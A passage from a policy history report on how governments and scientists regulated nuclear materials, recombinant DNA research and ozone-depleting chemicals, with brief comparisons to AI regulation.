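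The Indian government maintained that it had kept its promise, because the test was a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The claim was more plausible in 1974 than it sounds now. The United States had spent years studying nuclear explosions for digging canals and harbours, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members the benefits of such explosions. Washington had told India in 1970 that it would not accept this reading, but the original agreements did not explicitly rule it out. The pledge failed because it restricted only the purpose, and the same device could serve both the permitted purpose and the forbidden one.

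The suppliers reacted quickly, partly because a committee of exporting countries had been working since 1971 on a list of equipment that members should export only under safeguards. The committee, named after its Swiss chairman Claude Zangger, published the list less than four months after the test. France, a major exporter, had not joined the treaty, so in 1975 seven suppliers, including France and the Soviet Union, began meeting separately in London. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

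The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1978 on behalf of fifteen countries, required buyers to accept safeguards on what they bought and to promise not to use it for any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose. These conditions closed the loophole India had used. The guidelines also asked sellers to restrain exports of enrichment and reprocessing plants. This request revived part of the 1946 argument, because it treated certain plants as dangerous even when the buyer promised to use them peacefully.

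Suppliers lost business by exercising restraint. South Korea gave up buying a French reprocessing plant in 1976 under American pressure, and France later withdrew from a similar sale to Pakistan. West Germany, however, went ahead with a 1975 agreement to provide Brazil with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who had worked for a Dutch contractor to a European enrichment company, took designs home to Pakistan. Pakistan then bought the parts piecemeal from Western firms, a trade that a rule on selling whole plants did not cover.

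The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 was stricter than the guidelines. To receive American nuclear exports, a country without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, not just the imported items. It generally needed American consent before reprocessing American fuel, and it would lose supplies if it tested a nuclear device. In 1977, President Carter had put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely, hoping that other countries would follow, but Britain, France and Japan did not. President Reagan lifted the restriction in 1981, but American companies did not return to reprocessing, largely because it was expensive.

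The other suppliers did not require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities until 1992. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from the requirement, even though India's own test had led to the group's creation. India could again buy reactors and fuel without joining the treaty. The general rule remained, but the suppliers had made a large exception to it for commercial reasons and because the United States wanted India as a partner.

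The United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree in 1946, but they could cooperate over exports at the height of the Cold War because the new rules did not require either of them to give up any warheads. The rules denied the technology to third countries, which is also why many governments without nuclear weapons saw the guidelines as a cartel and as a breach of the treaty's promise to share peaceful technology.

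### Iraq's undeclared plants

Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted safeguards. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had not visited.

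The accounts of Iraq's declared material had been correct, but safeguards checked only what a government declared, and Iraq had not declared the rest. The agency could legally request special inspections elsewhere, but it had never done so to look for undeclared sites. When it tried to in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

Member states spent four years from 1993 working out a remedy, the Model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in May 1997. It extended control further, from nuclear material to the ability to produce it. A country that adopts the protocol must also report its uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit other locations, often at 24 hours' notice, and take samples from the surroundings to look for traces of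 undeclared work.

This case also counts against the idea that a rule must already be drafted when the triggering event occurs. No draft was ready in 1991, yet the IAEA's board agreed on one six years later. North Korea helped keep the problem in view during those years. The IAEA was also a permanent institution whose staff could keep working after public attention had moved elsewhere, an advantage that legislatures seldom have.

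More than 140 countries now apply the protocol. For a government with nothing to hide, the extra reports and visits are a small burden. But the protocol is voluntary, and Brazil and Argentina are among the countries with enrichment technology that have not signed it.

### Why fissile material is a strong control point

Nuclear weapons require fissile material, which cannot be mined in usable form. Producing it takes specialised plants and years of work, so relatively few governments have managed it. Inspectors can weigh and seal the material, and removing any of it leaves a shortfall, whereas a design can be copied, as Khan showed. Treaties against chemical and biological weapons are harder to verify, partly because many ordinary factories and laboratories could make the ingredients.

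The IAEA turns this into an accounting standard. A *significant quantity* is the approximate amount of material with which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium below 20%. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity soon enough for other governments to respond, so they check the most readily usable material most often.

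The standard gives regulators a definite number that follows from physics rather than from a guess about anyone's intentions. Proposals to regulate AI by computing power are attempts to find a similar measure.

Counting has limits, though. A large commercial reprocessing plant can separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% error in measuring that flow would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors there also have to rely on cameras, seals and knowledge of how the plant works. Advances in technology have also made production harder to control. The American enrichment plants of the 1940s were enormous, and Barnard and colleagues thought such plants probably always would be, but they warned that this was "not a law of nature". Modern plants are far smaller and easier to hide.

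### Iran's enrichment in 2026

Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has long argued that its right to peaceful nuclear energy includes enrichment. A 2015 agreement with six world powers capped Iran's enrichment level and the size of its stockpile for fifteen years, without settling that argument. Iran accepted closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the caps.

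By 2025 Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the UK Government's *Written ministerial statement Iran sanctions 8 September 2026* (2026). That stockpile contains about 240 kilograms of uranium-235, or nearly ten significant quantities. No other country without nuclear weapons has enriched uranium to this level, and the British government sees no credible civilian reason for it. Iran says it is not developing weapons.

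In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating and interrupted the counting of Iran's nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that Iran had not let inspectors return to the bombed sites or said what had happened to the highly enriched uranium. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Iran had declared a further enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began. The IAEA still does not know exactly where that plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

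That autumn, Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of earlier UN sanctions. The British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper (2025), told Parliament that these include a ban on all Iranian enrichment and reprocessing. Such a ban makes the activity unlawful whatever its purpose, much as the 1946 consultants had wanted for every country. Iran, Russia and China deny that the return of the sanctions was valid.

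A second war began in February 2026. On 17 June Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum to end it, in which Iran affirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons. They left limits on enrichment for later (Osmonbekov 2026, *'Iran just basically put its wish list into this'*). The two sides agreed that the minimum method of dealing with the enriched stockpile would be to dilute it inside Iran under IAEA supervision, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*.

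Critics objected that Iran had already made this promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and again in 2015, as Iran Watch's *The U.S.-Iran MoU* noted. Iran also agreed to maintain the "status quo" of its nuclear programme during the talks. In *The Nuclear Question*, the analyst Dolzikova found this phrasing odd, since the text could have specified a moratorium on enrichment, and observed that someone would first have to establish what the status quo was. The head of the IAEA said the pledge would need "very strong" verification, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026).

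Fighting had resumed by August, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026). *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Nakhoul and Irish, 2026) reported that by mid-November Trump was holding off from further bombing and counting on a naval blockade to win nuclear concessions. The US-funded Persian-language broadcaster Radio Farda reported that the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation insisted during the autumn that Iran would not give up enrichment. On 21 November, the Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled over an American demand for written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium stockpile and stop enriching.

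## Recombinant DNA: rules for experiments and their later relaxation, 1973 to 1986

The rules on recombinant DNA began in 1974, when biologists asked each other to stop some of their experiments. The technique had not harmed anyone and there was no product to sell, whereas governments began to control nuclear material after two bombs had destroyed cities. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, issued detailed laboratory rules in 1976 and started relaxing them less than three years later. Congress considered a law but never passed one.

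### Joining genes from different species

Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes how scientists typically join DNA from different organisms. Bacteria often carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, apart from their main chromosome. A biologist extracts plasmids, cuts them open with an enzyme, cuts DNA from another organism with the same kind of enzyme, and mixes the two. Some plasmids close up again with a piece of the foreign DNA inside. The biologist puts these back into bacteria, which copy the foreign piece every time they divide. The piece is usually one gene or less, among thousands of the bacterium's own. A flask of such bacteria can supply a gene for study or make a protein such as human insulin.

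The usual host was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a species that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His group considered putting the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object that SV40 could make human cells in culture look like tumour cells, and that *E. coli* grows in people. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed putting the hybrid into *E. coli*. Donald Fredrickson was the director of NIH when it wrote its rules.

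SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccines, and by 1973 the available information on several million recipients showed no change in their cancer rates. But nobody knew whether a new combination of genes would behave like the organisms the genes came from.

The method soon became much easier. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California told a Gordon Research Conference, an informal scientific meeting, that a newly found enzyme could splice DNA from different origins. He and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had already used it to join two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics. "Now we can combine any DNA," someone called out. The next morning the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The conference's two chairs warned in the letter that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked for a committee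 to recommend what to do (Singer and Soll, 1973). Boyer's demonstration to this group of specialists was the triggering event.

### The Berg letter and the Asilomar meeting

The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter published in *Science* that July, asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other virus DNA, which might then spread it through bacteria living in people. The signers also asked NIH to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and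 that the delay would hold up worthwhile research.

Boyer and Cohen, who had made the method practical, were among the eleven signers, so they were restricting their own work. Scientists everywhere observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Observing it was probably easier because it covered only some experiments, few laboratories could yet do them, and a meeting to reconsider the halt was only months away. AI developers announced pauses of their own in 2026.

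That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. About 150 molecular biologists attended, some 60 of them from outside the United States, along with 16 journalists who had agreed to publish nothing until it ended. The participants disagreed about which kinds of research were dangerous, and each group of specialists suspected that outsiders would restrict its field. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, made agreement easier by promoting the idea that scientists could breed weakened bacteria and plasmids that would die outside the laboratory, so that safety would not depend only on walls and air filters.

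On the third evening several lawyers explained how courts might treat an accident, and one suggested that the US Secretary of Labor might get final authority over the rules. Fredrickson thought this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. Berg called for a vote just before lunch on the last day. Only four or five people opposed the organisers' statement, but they included Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the letter asking for the halt.

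The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work resume, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. It recommended postponing a few experiments, such as copying genes for toxins. Because knowledge was poor, it called for standards that would be strict at first and change as scientists learned more. This is one practical response to Collingridge's dilemma, because a regulator who expects to revise a rule can adopt it before knowing how large the danger is.

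NIH had set up its advisory committee in October 1974, as the Berg letter requested. The committee first met the day after Asilomar ended and immediately adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The process moved so quickly because the warning, the proposal and the institution all came from the same small group of scientists.

### How the 1976 guidelines worked

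The final guidelines came out on 23 June 1976 and were stricter than the Asilomar statement, according to NIH (1976). They set two scales of containment, and most experiments had to meet a set level on each.

The physical scale ran from P1 to P4. P1 was the ordinary good practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for operations likely to spray droplets into the air. In a P3 laboratory, air flowed inward from the rest of the building to keep germs from drifting out. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets, with further barriers around them.

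The biological scale ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and approved plasmids or viruses to carry the foreign DNA. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacterium or the carrier until no more than about one cell in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 required tests in animals and other relevant environments to confirm this.

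A biologist who wanted to find a monkey gene by cutting up all of a monkey's DNA and putting the fragments into *E. coli* needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. Such "shotgun" experiments carried a higher estimated risk than work with one known gene, because nobody knew what every fragment did. Monkey DNA was the most worrying kind because it might contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Singer (1977) explained in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that NIH had not yet certified any EK3 system, so the work was possible only in the few P4 laboratories. The same experiment with bird DNA needed P3 and EK2. If the biologist first purified a single bird gene to 99% and showed that it was harmless, either requirement could drop by one level.

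NIH's guidelines prohibited some experiments, including those with genes for very powerful toxins and any deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment. For other experiments, the guidelines let scientists choose their research questions but controlled how they did the work.

### Public money as the control point

Enzymes and bacteria are cheap and easy to copy, so regulators could not count them as inspectors count plutonium. Research funding was easier to control because most American molecular biologists relied on public grants. Anyone applying to NIH now had to estimate the hazards, describe the containment and certify that suitable facilities existed. The scientific panels that judged applications also checked these points. Other federal agencies soon applied the guidelines to the research they funded. Funders later used grant conditions to control experiments with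 dangerous viruses too.

This method's weakness was that it did not cover private companies. The US Department of Commerce explained in *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* that the guidelines had "no legal effect" on private research. NIH created a voluntary scheme for companies in 1980. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their safety committees with NIH, and several had asked permission to grow more than ten litres of recombinant bacteria at a time, to make products such as human insulin and growth hormone. Johnson (1982) wrote in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that most of the industry had decided to comply.

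Companies had reasons to comply. A firm that ignored the accepted standard would have looked careless in court after an accident, and openly refusing to follow it might have revived the demand for a law. Still, the evidence of compliance comes mostly from companies that volunteered it, and NIH could not punish companies that did not comply.

### The dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts

The first serious challenge came from the Cambridge city council, after Harvard University planned to build a P3 laboratory in the city. The council held public hearings in June and July 1976, starting on the day NIH issued its guidelines. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who wanted to ban the research, told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were not scientists, according to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*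 reports that the council voted five to four to halt P3 and P4 experiments for three months. The council later extended the halt.

The council also appointed a review board of residents, among them a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor who ran a heating oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They listened to more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with a few additions. Vellucci tried to extend the ban by another 90 days, but the council agreed to only 30, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*. In February the council unanimously passed an ordinance, and The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that even Vellucci voted for it.

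The Cambridge City Council's ordinance required each institution to train its staff and submit a manual of procedures to a city committee. It covered institutions in the city regardless of who funded their work, so a council of non-specialists could regulate research that NIH could not. The ordinance did not drive the industry away. Cambridge Day credits the episode with leading to the later biotechnology boom in Kendall Square, although companies also had an obvious reason to settle near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A few other towns, New York State and Maryland also made the NIH guidelines compulsory.

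### Why Congress did not pass a law

Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits urged President Ford in July 1976 to extend the guidelines to all research. A committee of federal agencies agreed in 1977 that this would require a new law and proposed what it should contain. Members of Congress introduced a dozen or more bills, with proposals ranging from licences for laboratories to a complete moratorium. One bill passed its committee in the Senate and another passed its committees in the House, but neither reached the floor.

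A central dispute was whether a federal law should override stricter local rules. Harvard wanted it to, largely because of its experience in Cambridge, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. Some supporters of regulation wanted a federal minimum that towns could exceed. Both groups therefore wanted a federal law in principle, but no text was acceptable to both.

Scientists had also turned against legislation. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, recalls that NIH invited leading researchers in February 1977 to read passages from the proposed legislation, including its heavy penalties. They and their professional societies then appealed to Congress, which lost enthusiasm for the legislation over the next two years. The scientists whose warning had helped to produce rules quickly also helped to stop those rules from becoming law.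 Unlike the supporters of drug regulation in 1937 and 1962, Kennedy had no victims to cite when the opposition organised.

### Two readings of Asilomar

Admirers see Asilomar as responsible self-restraint because the scientists raised the alarm themselves, before any accident, and gave up experiments in a highly competitive field. For the fiftieth anniversary, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, compared the meeting with the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month later. They point out that individual scientists organised the meeting and nation states the treaty.

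Critics see the Asilomar conference as a way to keep the discussion narrow and the government out. Berg chose the participants, and almost all of them were experts in the research being discussed. The organisers concentrated on laboratory safety and left out the technique's possible use for weapons or for altering human beings. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate this work alone, but the conference never formally discussed it. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel prizewinner, openly worried that the recommendations would become legislation.

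A narrow agenda can leave problems unaddressed, and biological weapons were one of them. In 1982, NIH's advisory committee considered whether to prohibit using recombinant DNA to develop such weapons, and decided that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered the matter. That was legally reasonable, but the convention had no inspection system, so the decision relied on the kind of unverified promise that nuclear regulators had learned to distrust.

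Another anniversary study, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (2025), covers the politics in Europe. The European Molecular Biology Organization compared the American and British guidelines in 1976 and let each country choose between them. The European Science Foundation recommended the British version, and supporters of the two bodies then disagreed over which should be the main adviser on recombinant DNA in Western Europe. Britain did not have to rely on funding conditions alone, and in 1978 it used its health and safety law to require laboratories, including private ones, to notify the authorities of recombinant DNA work.

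The evidence suggests that researchers acted more from self-restraint than self-protection in 1974, and that this had reversed by 1977. When the Berg letter appeared, Congress had no bill on recombinant DNA before it, and the signers were making a real sacrifice. After the lawyers' evening session at Asilomar, and even more after the dispute in Cambridge, researchers had good reason to prefer writing the rules themselves.

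### The risk assessments of 1977 to 1979

By early 1977 NIH's advisers were revising the guidelines. Fredrickson admitted that the molecular biologists who wrote them had taken too little advice from specialists in infectious disease. In June 1977 infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn *E. coli* K-12 into a dangerous germ. The strain had lived in laboratories for decades and could no longer establish itself in a normal gut.

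NIH also wanted a direct test of the original fear, that bacteria might carry a tumour virus into an animal. Two of its virologists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily but does not appear to infect people. Working under P4 conditions, their team put the virus's complete DNA into K-12, gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth or injection, and tested the mice for antibodies that would reveal an infection. Opponents sued to stop the experiment, but a federal court ruled for the government in March 1978.

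The team published its results in *Science* in 1979. Mice that received live bacteria carrying the viral DNA in plasmids did not become infected, and hamsters injected with such bacteria did not develop tumours. Some other preparations were active. In one, the researchers put two copies of the viral DNA end to end in a virus that infects bacteria. When injected directly, these virus particles could infect mice and produced a few tumours in hamsters, but they were far less infectious than natural polyoma.

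The historian Susan Wright argued that NIH's advisers had chosen the test partly for its political effect. Grist quotes a planning meeting transcript in which one participant said that using known pathogens made more scientific sense but went "politically in the wrong direction", and another called the exercise "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Grist also reports that the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumours and that no major journal published the disturbing results. The papers in *Science* contradict both claims. Wright's complaint about the design is stronger, because an experiment with one virus in a weakened strain of bacteria cannot show that every combination is safe.

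It did bear on most of the work that scientists were actually doing, though. About 80% of recombinant DNA experiments used K-12.

### Relaxing the rules

NIH issued the first full revision of its rules in December 1978. It lowered the containment required for many experiments and exempted the safest ones. It also added a procedure for changing the rules. The 1976 version had lacked one, so the original containment levels had stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years while the evidence changed. To answer critics who wanted more public influence, the government enlarged the advisory committee from its original 14 scientists to 25 members, at least six with expertise in areas such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Local safety committees had to include two people from outside the institution.

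NIH relaxed the rules further in January 1980, when it lowered the physical containment required for many K-12 experiments and let researchers notify their local committee instead of NIH. In July 1981 it exempted most K-12 work from the rules. That year David Baltimore, a signer of the Berg letter, and his colleague Allan Campbell proposed turning the remaining rules into a voluntary code. The advisory committee rejected the idea and voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 for a plan that kept the rules compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

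Talbot reported that by 1983 scientists had copied millions of recombinant DNA molecules in thousands of laboratories without any demonstrated hazard. A clean record under strict containment could mean that the containment worked or that there was little to contain. The record stayed clean as NIH relaxed its containment requirements, which suggests that ordinary laboratory work posed little hazard. NIH could relax its guidelines by publishing a proposal and holding a committee vote. If Congress had written the 1976 containment levels into a statute, each change might have needed another law.

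### Regulating products or the process

NIH had originally banned outright the release of recombinant organisms outdoors, and laboratory evidence about K-12 did little to show whether such releases were safe. In 1983 NIH approved a field test of bacteria that scientists had altered to protect crops from frost. Opponents sued, and a federal judge stopped the test in 1984 because NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects. By then, companies were developing products that had no clear route to approval.

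The White House responded in June 1986 with the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided products among existing agencies under existing laws. The Food and Drug Administration would review medicines and foods, the Department of Agriculture would review plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency would review pesticides and many microbes. The framework was based on the principle that a product's risks depend on what it is and how people will use it, and that using recombinant DNA does not by itself make a product dangerous. Human insulin made by bacteria had already gone through the ordinary drug approval process in 1982.

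Regulation therefore moved from research towards release, but it did not become regulation of use, because many products still needed approval before field testing or sale. The Department of Agriculture also did not fully follow the principle. Its 1987 rules applied to plants engineered with DNA from plant pests, so whether it reviewed a plant still depended on how the plant was made.

The European Community chose the opposite principle in 1990. Its directives covered genetically modified organisms as a class, both in laboratories and in the open, and required developers to get authorisation before releasing one. This *process-based* regulation depends on how an organism was made, whereas *product-based* regulation depends on the organism's characteristics. A process rule is easier to apply to unfamiliar products, because a regulator can tell that they are covered without knowing their dangers.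 But it can also treat nearly identical plants very differently. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants changed by new gene-editing methods fell under the full rules, while plants from older breeding methods, which use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, remained exempt.

In 2023 the European Commission proposed revising the rules for plants made with new genomic techniques, which can change a plant's existing genes at chosen places. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments reached a deal in December 2025. Plants whose limited changes could also have come from conventional breeding would be exempt from most of the rules on genetically modified organisms, though suppliers would have to label the seeds. Other edited plants, including any bred to tolerate herbicides, would still need full authorisation.

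## Ozone-depleting chemicals: from banning spray cans to limiting production, 1974 to 1990

Rules on recombinant DNA began with research and moved towards products, while rules on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of industrial chemicals, began with products and moved towards production. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit how much of the chemicals each country could make. The same chemicals came under a use rule first and an upstream control second, so the two can be compared.

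### The Molina and Rowland hypothesis

CFCs don't burn, have low toxicity and cost little to make. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel sprays, blow bubbles into plastic foam and clean electronics. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that CFCs were dangerous because they were so stable. Rain does not wash CFCs out of the air, so they last for decades and drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule, and a further reaction frees the atom to destroy another. With less ozone, more of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and damages crops would reach the ground.

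Restricting particular uses of a technology normally spares harmless users. CFCs had few harmless uses, because nearly every product containing them eventually leaked. A tonne of CFCs from hairspray did the same damage to the ozone layer as a tonne from refrigerators, regardless of the country where it was released.

### The 1978 ban on spray cans

Spray cans were the obvious first target because they accounted for more than half of American CFC consumption and other propellants were available. Many consumers and companies switched before the government acted. The household products company Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFC propellants, and other large firms followed. CFC emissions from aerosols fell by about two-fifths between 1973 and 1977, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products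 Begins October 15* (1978).

In March 1978 the EPA, the FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission ordered an end to "non-essential" CFC propellants. From 15 October, chemical companies could no longer make CFCs for most spray cans. Companies had to stop filling the cans with CFCs in December and stop shipping them across state lines the following April. The agencies exempted some inhaled medicines, insecticides and aircraft maintenance sprays. The order restricted manufacturers, but it was still a use rule, because they could make as many CFCs as they liked for refrigerators.

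In April 1980 the EPA announced that the United States meant to freeze all CFC production at 1979 levels, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. But public interest had faded after the spray-can ban, and the Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, had little sympathy for wider controls. The National Academy of Sciences also lowered its forecast of ozone loss from about 16% to between 2% and 4%. Governments did not agree to limit production until 1987, seven years after the EPA's proposal.

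### Growth in other uses

The ban cut American use of CFCs in aerosols by about 95% and eliminated nearly half of the country's total CFC consumption, according to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993). But CFC use in refrigeration, foam and solvents grew so much that by 1985 the country was using more CFCs than before 1974.

World figures followed a similar course. Companies that reported their output made 812,500 tonnes of the two main types, CFC-11 and CFC-12, in 1974. Their output fell to 599,400 tonnes in 1982 and was back up to 806,800 tonnes by 1987, according to UNFCCC's *Production and Atmospheric Release*, a set of industry figures on the UN climate convention's website. Sales of the two gases by use, in thousands of tonnes, show where the growth came from:

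| Use | 1976 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | 432 | 224 |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 155 | 224 |
| Insulating foam | 59 | 168 |
| Other foam | 53 | 86 |
| Everything else | 52 | 47 |
| Total | 751 | 749 |

These totals combine UNFCCC's *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* and *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (both 2002). Use in spray cans fell by 208,000 tonnes, and other uses grew by 206,000. The table leaves out CFC-113, a solvent that electronics firms used for cleaning. Its production rose from 60,000 to 197,000 tonnes over the same decade, so the combined output of the three gases rose by about a sixth.

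The ban was still worthwhile, since total use would presumably have been higher without it. It also delayed some of the damage, because a spray can releases its gas almost at once, while insulating foam holds it for decades. Annual releases of CFC-11 and CFC-12 were about 6% lower in 1987 than in 1974, although production had almost recovered. But the amount of CFC-11 stored in products had doubled, and most of it would escape later.

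The ban may even have helped other uses grow. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that the ban left American producers with too much capacity, which held down their prices for more than a decade.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it came into force in January 1989. It covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Each industrial country had to keep its production and consumption of the CFCs at or below 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut both to 80% of those levels from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. The treaty froze halons at 1986 levels from 1992.

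*Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988) defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. This let governments calculate a country's consumption without tracing how customers used the chemicals. The treaty also weighted each gas by its power to destroy ozone, so a country could make more of one CFC if it made correspondingly less of another. In the United States, the EPA divided the national limit into tradable allowances, which it gave to producers and importers according to their 1986 volumes.

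A ban on one use, unlike a cap, leaves other uses free to grow. Suppose a country uses 100 tonnes of CFCs a year, 60 in spray cans and 40 in everything else. A complete ban on CFCs in spray cans cuts the total to 40 tonnes. If the other uses then grow by 10% a year, they reach 104 tonnes after ten years, more than the country used before the ban. At 5% a year, close to the actual growth in other uses of CFC-11 and CFC-12 between 1976 and 1986, they pass 100 tonnes after 19 years.

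Now suppose the government caps the total at 100 tonnes instead. New uses can still appear, but only if old ones use less gas. Prices rise, and the customers who can switch most easily do so first. If the government lowers the cap to 50 tonnes, the total falls to 50 however many new uses people invent. The ban cuts consumption more than the cap does at first, but consumption can rise again under the ban as people find new uses.

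Banning each new use of a chemical as it appears is slow because someone must judge whether the use is essential and what could replace it. During the 1980s, companies found new applications for CFCs in thousands of products. In 1990, Congress ordered a ban on nonessential CFC products in addition to production limits. The EPA's 1993 rule implementing the ban prohibited CFC-propelled party streamers and noise horns, but exempted red pepper sprays for repelling bears and sprays for preserving old documents. The agency expected the production phase-out to force industry to find alternatives even for products that the rule did not cover. General-purpose AI models can similarly gain new uses that a list of banned uses does not cover.

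### How much the ozone hole mattered

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation on the ozone layer but set no limits. Two months later British scientists reported that a large share of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. This "ozone hole" is the obvious explanation for the Montreal Protocol, and IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes the treaty as "spurred on" by the discovery.

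Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, disagreed. He told the US Senate that the treaty was preventive action resting on "scientific theories rather than on proven facts", not a response to harmful events. The timing supports him on the science, because scientists were still debating during the negotiations whether the hole had natural causes, and confirmed the role of CFCs only after the signing. Benedick had an interest in presenting his treaty as foresight, but DuPont, the largest CFC producer, also relied on forecasts. In June 1986 two of its scientists modelled what would happen if production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They knew from industry data that growth in other uses had more than offset the fall in aerosol use.

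Maxwell and Briscoe call the ozone hole a political trigger, even if it was not a scientific one, and this seems the best reading. The hole drew press and public attention that a slow decline in ozone would not have, and it helped end the political stalemate. The case for limiting production rested on the chemistry and on the growth in CFC use.

Proof mattered more in the later decision to phase out CFCs. In March 1988 an international panel linked CFCs to the Antarctic ozone hole and found unexpectedly large ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. In London in June 1990, governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out of the main CFCs by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

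### DuPont and the cost of substitutes

A production cap on CFCs was practical because relatively few companies made them. The United States had five producers in 1978, and in the mid-1970s DuPont alone had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. But this concentration cannot explain why governments waited until 1987 to agree on a cap, since it already existed when they banned spray cans.

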